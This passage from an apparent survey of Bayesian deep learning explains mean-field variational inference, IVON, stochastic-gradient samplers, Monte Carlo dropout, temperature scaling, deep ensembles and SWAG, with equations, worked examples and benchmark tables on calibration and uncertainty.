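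Wide networks have a more severe problem. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proved that, for activation functions such as tanh, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, show why by working out the case without an activation function. Suppose a network with one input, $f(x)=\sum_jv_ju_jx$, has $H$ hidden units and prior variances of 1 for each $u_j$ and $1/H$ for each $v_j$. If 100 examples with noise variance 1 and inputs of mean square 1 have a least-squares slope of 1, the exact posterior in the wide limit predicts a slope of 0.99.

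If the weights are independent, the network can produce a slope $w$ only by moving their means away from zero, which adds at least $\sqrt H\,w$ nats to the KL term and improves the fit by at most $100w$ nats. With more than 10,000 units, the increase always exceeds the improvement, so the best mean-field solution predicts zero everywhere. In a network with 10,000 units, a correlation of just 0.01 between each unit's two weights would give a slope of 1 and add only half a nat in total, but the mean-field family excludes the correlations needed to fit the data. Giving the KL term less weight can restore either the mean or the variance, but Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that no schedule of the kind they study restores both.

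Mean-field inference can overestimate the uncertainty of predictions as well as underestimate it, although textbooks usually warn of underestimation. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in linear regression with a prior that treats all directions alike, the average predictive variance over the training inputs is at least as large under the mean-field approximation as under the exact posterior.

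The earlier example of two weights that affect the training outputs only through their sum illustrates this. The mean-field solution keeps only the diagonal of $A$, which makes the variance of the weights' difference far too small but nearly doubles the variance of their sum, from 0.020 to 0.039. Predictions on inputs similar to the training data depend on the sum, so they become underconfident.

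More weights make this worse. If 1,024 weights share the same total information about one direction, the exact variance for a familiar input of length 1 is still 0.01, but the mean-field variance rises to 0.91. That is close to the prior's value of 1, even though the data determine the prediction well. Lowering the posterior temperature can correct this excess variance on familiar inputs, which is one explanation for the cold-posterior puzzle. Odgers and colleagues prove their results only for linear regression. In a small test on networks with two hidden layers, widening the layers from 16 to 512 units also widened the error bars where there were data.

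### IVON and large networks

These results, together with disappointing experiments, led many researchers to doubt that variational inference could work at scale. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) challenged that view with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It needs about as much computation as Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, which scales each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradients.

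IVON scales the step by an estimate of the curvature, and uses the same estimate to set the variance. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the average loss on a batch, evaluated at a random draw $\theta=\mu+\tau z$. The curvature estimate is $\hat h=\hat gz/\tau$. By the same integration by parts as before, its average is the expected second derivative, so the method needs no second backward pass. IVON keeps a running average $h$ of these estimates and updates

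$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\,\frac{\hat g+\delta\mu}{h+\delta},\qquad \tau=\frac1{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay and, in practice, momentum smooths $\hat g$. A single $\hat h$ can be negative, so the update of $h$ includes a correction that keeps $h+\delta$ positive.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on 49 billion tokens. The model with 773 million weights reached a perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token) of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a common version of Adam. On ImageNet, a network with 26 million weights reached an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022 with IVON, compared with 75.2% and 0.066 with AdamW, and 76.6% and 0.038 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

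The ImageNet result averages the predictions of 64 draws from $q$. With the mean weights alone, accuracy was 77.3%, but the ECE was 0.035, little better than with plain gradient descent. The higher accuracy therefore came mostly from training with noise, and the better calibration mostly from averaging. Training takes about as much computation as usual, but prediction with 64 draws takes 64 times as much.

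On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, Shen and colleagues compared IVON with other methods:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON used the same mean-field family as Bayes by Backprop and did much better, so much of the earlier disappointing performance was due to optimisation. IVON was less impressive at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.867 for ordinary training when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. A single IVON run also had a worse NLL than the deep ensemble, though the ensemble takes five times as much training.

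Good predictions do not show that $q$ is close to the posterior. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of processors. But the winning entry combined five separate runs, so it was not a mean-field approximation. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a unit's inputs using statistics from the batch.

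Researchers still use IVON. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), for example, applies it in a study of how models learn from examples in their input. Other recent methods, such as VIKING (2025), drop the independence assumption. Odgers and colleagues suggest that the excess variance they found may explain why dropping it helps.

### Turning descent into sampling

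Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed a sampler that differs from ordinary minibatch training by one term. If $\nabla\tilde M$ is the batch estimate of the gradient of minus the log posterior, each step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\tilde M(\theta)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z,$$

where $z$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. With an exact gradient, this is HMC with one leapfrog step of size $\sqrt\varepsilon$ per fresh momentum and no acceptance test.

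The noise keeps the weights from settling at a minimum, and its size determines how far they spread. A single weight with $M=\lambda\theta^2/2$ has posterior variance $1/\lambda$. Each step pulls the weight towards zero by a fraction $\varepsilon\lambda/2$, which reduces its variance by a fraction of about $\varepsilon\lambda$, and the noise adds $\varepsilon$ to the variance. These effects balance when the variance is $1/\lambda$, which matches the posterior. Doubling the variance of the noise would double the variance of the weight.

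Finite steps make the balance inexact, and without an acceptance test nothing corrects the error. The long-run variance is $1/\lambda$ divided by $1-\varepsilon\lambda/4$, which is 2.6% too large when $\varepsilon\lambda=0.1$ and 33% too large when $\varepsilon\lambda=1$.

Batch noise is a second source of bias. If the gradient estimate has variance $V$, it adds $\varepsilon^2V/4$ to the variance of each step. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller cuts the variance from injected noise tenfold and the variance from batch noise a hundredfold, so the injected noise dominates when steps are small enough. Welling and Teh therefore shrink the step sizes towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The early steps then behave like ordinary training and the later ones like sampling.

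The step size may have to be very small. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, and a model that fits well, $V$ is about $500\lambda$, which inflates the posterior variance by a factor of about $1+125\varepsilon\lambda$. Keeping this inflation to 10% requires $\varepsilon\lambda=0.0008$. The sampler then takes about 2,500 steps, or five passes through the data, to become nearly independent of its starting point, and 500 passes in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Rescaling the directions helps when their curvatures are known. Welling and Teh acknowledged that crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps, a full pass, and that the method is "not a silver bullet". Their experiments used a two-parameter mixture, logistic regression and independent component analysis, not deep networks.

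### Friction and cyclical steps

Langevin sampling moves by a random walk, which HMC was designed to avoid. However, HMC fails with minibatch gradients because their noise randomly perturbs the momentum, and the energy keeps rising on average. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, proved that the distribution spreads steadily and tends towards a uniform one. Acceptance tests could correct this error, but frequent tests would cancel the computation saved by using minibatches, and infrequent ones would reject most of the moves.

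Their remedy was friction, which removes energy as fast as the noise adds it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\varepsilon\nabla\tilde M(\theta)-\varepsilon Cr+\sqrt{2\varepsilon(C-\hat B)}\,z .$$

Here $C$ is the friction, and $\hat B$ is an estimate of the batch noise strength $B=\varepsilon V/2$. If the estimate is right, the injected noise and the batch noise together balance the friction, and the posterior is the stationary distribution in the limit of small steps. With very strong friction, the previous momentum decays immediately and the method reduces to Langevin sampling.

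In practice, nobody knows $B$. As *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) explains, users choose $C$ and inject enough noise to balance the friction by itself. The batch noise adds to this, so the samples spread too widely. If $B$ is a tenth of $C$, the momentum has about 10% too much energy. Smaller steps reduce $B$ but slow the sampler.

Small steps also tend to keep the sampler near one peak of the posterior. In *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) varied the step size in repeated cycles. Large steps at the start of each cycle move the weights to a new peak, and smaller steps then sample the region around it. They proved convergence bounds for the method and ran it on problems as large as ImageNet. Each cycle takes many training steps, so a practical run visits only a few of the posterior's peaks.

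## Monte Carlo dropout, 2015 to 2020

In 2015 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, at the University of Cambridge, argued that many people were already doing approximate Bayesian inference without knowing it, because they trained their networks with dropout. They could get uncertainty estimates by leaving dropout on at prediction time, running the network many times on the same input, and measuring how much its outputs varied. Variational inference and stochastic gradient samplers, by contrast, require changes to how the network is trained.

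### Dropout as a training trick

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to limit overfitting. Each time a training example passes through the network, each unit stays active with probability $p$ and otherwise outputs zero, so the other units can't depend on it too closely. People normally switch dropout off to make predictions. To keep the average signal the same, they either multiply the weights by $p$ when predicting or divide the surviving outputs by $p$ during training.

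Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps randomly dropping units at prediction time and averages the outputs of many forward passes to get the prediction. Such averaging was not new, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave a reason to treat the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty.

### From random masks to a posterior

Let $M$ be the matrix of weights that lead from one layer of $K$ units to the next. Deleting a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pass uses the random matrix

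$$W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\dots,z_K),\qquad z_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability }p\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The masks therefore define a distribution $q(\theta)$ over weights, with $M$ as its adjustable parameters. Variational inference fits $q$ by minimising the negative of the evidence lower bound, which is the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior. One can estimate the expectation for each example from a single draw $\hat\theta_n$, which means running example $n$ with a fresh mask. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this gives the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$. For the KL term, suppose the prior on each weight has mean zero and variance $s^2$. A unit's outgoing weights $m$ contribute $\lVert m\rVert^2/2s^2$ when the unit is present and nothing when it is absent, so on average they contribute $p\lVert m\rVert^2/2s^2$.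 The rest of the KL term does not depend on $M$. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2/N$ gives

$$\frac1N\sum_n\tfrac12\big(y_n-f(x_n;\hat\theta_n)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{2Ns^2}.$$

This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay $\lambda$. If $q$ approximates the posterior, averaging $S$ passes approximates the posterior predictive. Its mean and variance are

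$$\hat y=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}f(x^*;\theta^{(s)}),\qquad \mathrm{Var}\approx\sigma^2+\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}f(x^*;\theta^{(s)})^2-\hat y^2 .$$

The noise term $\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric part of the predictive variance, and the rest is epistemic. Rearranging the expression for $\lambda$ gives $\sigma^2=2N\lambda s^2/p$, so for a given prior and dropout rate, doubling the weight decay doubles the assumed noise variance. In their experiments, Gal and Ghahramani chose $\sigma^2$ to maximise the log-likelihood on validation data and calculated $\lambda$ from that value. Classification needs no separate noise term.

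### The first experiments

Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout on ten regression data sets with 308 to 515,345 examples. They used small networks with dropout rates (the probability of deleting a unit) of 0.05 and 0.005. On all ten data sets, MC dropout had a higher test log-likelihood than Graves's variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. On Boston house prices, the scores were −2.46 for MC dropout, −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for Graves's method. MC dropout's lead over probabilistic backpropagation ranged from 0.015 to 0.12 nats.

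These scores are weak evidence about the epistemic part of the uncertainty. With a dropout rate of zero, the network scored −2.59 on the house prices, almost matching probabilistic backpropagation, even though its error bars came entirely from the tuned noise term.

In a more relevant test, networks extrapolated from about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout switched off predicted a value that made no sense and gave no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's average prediction was also wrong, but the spread of its predictions grew with distance from the data when the network used rectified linear units. With tanh units, the spread stayed bounded.

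### Referring uncertain patients

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied MC dropout to diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina. They trained their networks on images from a public competition and tested them on 53,576 others. They used the average over passes as the probability of disease and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They simulated referring the most uncertain images to a doctor and measured performance on the rest. The table gives the AUROC, here the probability that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one. Messidor is a separate collection of 1,200 images that they did not use for training.

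| Images referred | Competition, mild or worse | Competition, moderate or worse | Messidor, mild or worse | Messidor, moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.936 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0.898 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| 20% | 0.908 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| 30% | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.978 |

For detecting mild or worse disease in the competition images, referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, while referring a random 20% left it at about 87%. Leibig and colleagues also ranked images by the entropy of the ordinary output, with dropout switched off. This helped less, and for mild disease it did worse than random referral until about 30% of the images were referred. The entropy of the output averaged over dropout masks worked about as well as the standard deviation. The benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over masks,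 and doesn't require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The method was less good at recognising images that were not of retinas. Leibig and colleagues showed the networks 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet. Uncertainty was somewhat higher for these than for retinal images, but it was also so high for many retinal images that the two groups were hard to tell apart by uncertainty alone. A separate network, trained to reconstruct the disease detector's internal features, distinguished them much more clearly.

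### Does the spread shrink as data grow?

Referral only requires ranking cases correctly, but an agent deciding whether to keep exploring also needs to know how far its uncertainty has fallen. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), argued that dropout at a fixed rate cannot provide this information. They proved that duplicating every example in the training set leaves the trained dropout distribution unchanged if the regulariser also stays the same. They called the result "somewhat contrived", but it means an agent using this method cannot distinguish seeing something once from seeing it a thousand times.

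A network with one weight shows the problem. Suppose training has settled on a weight of 2, the keep probability is 0.9, and the software divides surviving values by 0.9. For an input of 1, the output is 2.22 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The mean is 2 and the variance is $0.9\times2.22^2-2^2=0.44$, regardless of the number of training examples. By contrast, if the prior and noise variances are 1 and every training input is 1, the exact posterior variance after $N$ examples is $1/(N+1)$, which is 0.09 after ten examples and 0.0001 after 10,000.

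Because the formula for $\lambda$ contains $N$, more data weakens the weight decay, which allows a larger weight and so a wider spread. Using more units narrows the spread. If 100 units each carry a hundredth of the weight, the random deletions partly cancel and the variance falls to 0.0044. This reduction depends on the size of the network, not on the amount of data.

In the one-weight network, one drawn function in ten is zero everywhere. Gal pointed out the same behaviour in larger networks with a single input in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), his introduction to his doctoral thesis. He thought a posterior probably should not behave this way and suggested switching off dropout on the input.

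### A singular approximation

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a flaw in the derivation that Ghahramani had helped to write. In the one-weight example, $q$ puts all its probability on two values, 0 and 2.22. The true posterior is a continuous density, so it gives those two values zero probability. This makes $q$ singular with respect to the posterior. The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which variational inference is meant to minimise, is defined only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under the posterior, so here it is undefined.

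Gal and Ghahramani had dealt with this by replacing each exact value with a very narrow Gaussian. The KL term then depends on the width they choose. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a Gaussian at zero contributes 6.4 nats per weight if its width is 0.001 and 13.3 nats if its width is one millionth, and this grows without limit as the width shrinks. Training is unaffected because the growing part does not depend on $M$. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his thesis, Gal proposed another fix, restricting the prior to the finite set of numbers a computer can represent.

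Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same objective once one subtracts the part that grows without limit. This gives the training procedure a better justification, but the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence. Maximising the objective over the prior's settings, as MacKay maximised the evidence over $\alpha$, may therefore give poor results. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users usually have to tune those settings on validation data.

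They found a worse problem with a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise, which Diederik Kingma and colleagues had also interpreted as variational inference. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) had already shown that the variant's prior generally does not lead to a proper posterior, which leaves variational inference with no posterior to approximate.

Even when the objective is well defined, the approximating distribution $q$ may be too restricted to represent the posterior, as Foong and colleagues proved for gaps between clusters of data.

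### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accepted that a fixed rate is a defect and proposed learning it from the data. The derivation above ignored parts of the KL term that depend only on $p$. Including them, a layer with $K$ inputs contributes

$$\frac{p}{2s^2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so it pushes the dropout rate up towards that value. The data misfit term pushes the rate down, and its weight in the objective grows with $N$ while the entropy's weight stays fixed. The learned dropout rate should therefore fall as the amount of data grows.

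Gradient descent can't adjust $p$ through masks that are exactly 0 or 1, so Gal and colleagues replaced them with

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac1t\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\Big),$$

where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $u$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and $t=0.1$. Most values of $\tilde z$ are very close to 0 or 1, but they change smoothly with $p$. The name comes from the Concrete distribution, which these values follow.

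In a test on noisy points from a straight line, the learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell. In labelling every pixel of a road scene, learned rates gave a 67.4% overlap with the correct regions, compared with 67.2% for a hand-tuned rate and 65.8% without dropout. Calibration also improved. Regression results were mixed. The log-likelihood on yacht data rose from −1.37 with hand-tuned rates to −0.77 with learned ones, but on concrete strength it fell from −2.82 to −3.12. Gal's thesis reported a similar problem. For one assumed noise level, a rate of 0.5 raised the lower bound but worsened the test log-likelihood, compared with no dropout.

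In the one-weight network, learning the dropout rate overcorrects and makes the variance too small. With prior and noise variances of 1 and targets that average 2, the best keep probability $p$ satisfies $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2N^2}{N+1}$. The table compares the resulting variance with the exact one.

| Examples | Learned dropout | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
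| 10 | 0.00000004 | 0.09 |

The distribution allows only two values for the weight, zero and one other. Once the data have ruled out zero, it can't represent any uncertainty about the weight's exact size. Larger networks have many more combinations of values available, so their distributions need not collapse this quickly. Still, Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee on its error relative to exact inference.

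### Useful without being exact

Another defense of MC dropout is that its estimates can be useful even if they approximate the posterior poorly. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022), a review of medical applications, concluded that the method accurately estimates uncertainty for image-reading networks. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2019), averaging over dropout masks improved the performance of three networks by 1.4% to 2.2%, but did not significantly improve it for melanoma.

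The defence works well for referral, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten would send the same patients to the doctor. It is weaker when a system acts on the size of the uncertainty, for example by proceeding without a human whenever the spread falls below a fixed threshold. Someone then has to check that threshold on data like those the system will be used on, because the derivation doesn't guarantee the right scale.

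Other methods now generally outperform MC dropout. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and researchers generally consider it worse calibrated than deep ensembles and Laplace methods. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles clearly outperformed MC dropout on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles also did better in Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 test under distribution shift. For language models, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists MC dropout among the resource-intensive methods that require full training.

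Monte Carlo dropout is still a standard baseline. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats it as one of five main families of methods. Its set-up varies considerably between papers. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes a version that adds dropout only before the last layer of an already trained network and draws 20 samples, while *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) trains with dropout throughout the network and searches for the best dropout rate between 0.05 and 0.35. Results for "MC dropout" in different papers may therefore come from quite different approximations.

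Monte Carlo dropout is attractive mainly because it needs only one trained network and no extra weights. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* (2026) chose it for computational efficiency on three medical imaging tasks, using 50 forward passes per image and hand-picked dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. The repeated passes slow prediction, but an ensemble of five would have required training five networks for each task.

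## Deep ensembles and the first large tests, 2016 to 2023

Image classifiers became far more accurate in the 2010s, but their predicted probabilities became less reliable. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old five-layer design, with a 110-layer residual network, in which blocks of layers add corrections to their inputs. The residual network was more accurate on CIFAR-100, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, which gave it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, against 0.049 for LeNet.

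In their experiments, expected calibration error (ECE) grew as networks became deeper or wider, and batch normalisation and weaker weight decay also increased it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the cross-entropy further only by making the network more confident. Late in one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood (NLL) got worse. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so designers who reduced it were moving closer to maximum likelihood.

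### A repair with one number

Guo and colleagues found that a very simple correction removed most of the problem. Temperature scaling divides the network's outputs $z_k$ by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)} .$$

One trains the network as usual, freezes it, and chooses the $T$ that minimises NLL on a validation set. Finding $T$ takes a fraction of a second. If the network's outputs for two classes are 4 and 1, its confidence is 0.95 at $T=1$ and 0.82 at $T=2$. Changing $T$ never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

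This cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for the residual network on CIFAR-100, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. A full matrix in place of $T$, with about 10,000 constants for 100 classes, overfitted the validation set and raised the CIFAR-100 ECE to 0.255.

A Bayesian method that needs many times more computation than ordinary training therefore has to do better than temperature scaling, which fits a single number, $T$. Temperature scaling leaves room for improvement because it applies the same $T$ to every input, familiar or not. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the validation and test data came from the same distribution.

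### Training the same network several times

Six months earlier, three researchers at DeepMind had proposed another simple method. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the following recipe:

1. Train each network with a proper scoring rule, meaning a loss that, like cross-entropy, only the true probabilities minimise in expectation. For regression, the network outputs both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the loss is the Gaussian NLL, $\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x)+(y-\mu(x))^2/2\sigma^2(x)$ plus a constant.
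2. Train $M$ networks, typically five, on the whole training set. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different random order.
3. Average the predicted probabilities, giving every network equal weight.

For regression, the mean and variance of the combined prediction are

$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

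The first term of the variance is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If five networks predict 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, each with a noise variance of 0.5, the total variance is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

Statisticians often make the members of an ensemble differ by training each on a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this hurt performance. Random initial weights and shuffled training data made the networks differ enough. The researchers also tried adding training inputs altered slightly to increase the loss, which helped on some data sets but was optional.

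On the ten regression data sets that Gal and Ghahramani had used, the ensemble had a better NLL than MC dropout on eight, but a larger root-mean-square error on eight as well. Part of the NLL advantage probably came from letting the noise variance depend on the input, since the dropout networks had used a single value for each data set. The ImageNet experiment isolates the effect of averaging better, because it changed only the number of networks:

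| Networks | Error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. MC dropout still gave highly confident predictions for some letters, while the ensemble's predictions became more uncertain as the researchers added networks. The networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

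### The 2019 test under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, each at five strengths. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They could not get full variational inference to work well on ImageNet.

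The table gives the ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
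| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became stronger, but at different rates. Temperature scaling did well on mildly corrupted images. Its ECE at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10 was 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble, but the ensemble was clearly better at the upper quartile. The constant $T$ that suited clean images was too small for badly corrupted ones, which the network misclassified far more often.

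The ensemble also had the best Brier score, a proper scoring rule that measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities and reflects both accuracy and calibration. Its median on ImageNet was 0.667, compared with 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.733 for the ordinary network. MC dropout scored 0.754, worse than the ordinary network, although its ECE was lower.

The ranking was different on other kinds of data. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference was the most robust method, so results on MNIST were a poor guide to larger problems. In a text test, networks learned to classify newsgroup posts on ten topics and then received posts on ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the unfamiliar topics. Both last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary network.

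To test models that predict clicks on online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing some of the categorical inputs with random values. Under this shift, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's ECE was 0.100, so it was no better calibrated than a single network, though it had the best median Brier score. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the values were random.

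In another test, networks trained to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences were tested on a mix of those classes and 60 unknown ones. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of ten did better only because it had ten times as many weights as one network. They doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit, though adding more, up to 50, still helped.

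### Different starts reach different functions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed an explanation. The training loss has many minima at which the network computes different functions, and each random start leads to a different minimum. Dropout, variational inference and similar methods explore only the area around one minimum, where the functions are similar.

To test this, they measured how often pairs of networks predicted different classes. Networks saved at different points in one training run mostly predicted the same classes, while networks trained from different starting weights differed much more, even when they were equally accurate. They then sampled weights around a trained network in several ways, including dropout and Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. Some samples were far from the original weights, but their predictions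 were still close to the original network's.

The contrast was large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 classifiers photographs of house numbers and measured how much the networks in each group of five disagreed. Their measure of disagreement is proportional to the epistemic term in the entropy split.

| How they obtained the five networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
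| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with a few correlated directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Averaging the networks' predictions reduces overconfidence only if the networks make different mistakes. If five networks all give the same wrong class a probability of 0.95, their average does too. If each gives 0.95 to a different class, the average gives no class more than about 0.2.

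Earlier researchers had found curved paths between separate minima along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this, but the network's function still changes along these paths. They also tested the cyclical sampler of Zhang and colleagues, which periodically raises its step size to reach new minima. The functions it found were less diverse than those from separate starts, perhaps because all the cycles in a run share one starting point.

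The evidence about variational inference is less direct, because Fort and colleagues did not train variational networks. They used Gaussians built from ordinary training runs as stand-ins. High disagreement also does not prove that a method approximates the posterior well, since samples from the true posterior might disagree more or less.

### SWAG

Some local methods are nevertheless quite effective. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, introduced SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian. Late in training, one holds the learning rate at a fairly high constant value, so that the weights keep moving around the minimum instead of settling. One records the weights $\theta_i$ at intervals, usually once per epoch (a full pass through the data), and fits a Gaussian to them:

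$$q(\theta)=\mathcal N\Big(\bar\theta,\ \tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\frac{1}{2(K-1)}\hat D\hat D^{T}\Big).$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average of the recorded weights and $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds each weight's own variance. The columns of $\hat D$ are the last $K$ deviations from the running average, which capture correlations between weights without storing a full covariance matrix. Both parts include the weights' variances, so each is multiplied by one half. The method stores $K+2$ extra copies of the network and adds almost nothing to the training time.

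The Gaussian describes the weights that gradient descent visits, and their distribution need not match the posterior. Suppose a single weight has posterior variance $1/\lambda$ and the gradient noise has variance $V$. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the weight's variance during training settles at about $\eta V/2\lambda$. Flatter directions correctly get more variance, but the variance also grows in proportion to the learning rate, and its scale is correct only if $\eta V=2$. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory linking gradient descent to the posterior rests on assumptions that fail for deep networks. The Gaussian still matched the measured shape of the posterior well in the directions in which the weights had moved during training, but they expected it to underestimate the variance in most other directions.

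On CIFAR-100, with a 164-layer network, they compared SWAG with deep ensembles:

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 0.692 |
| SWAG | 1 | 0.660 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 0.648 |
| Three SWAG runs combined | 3 | 0.618 |

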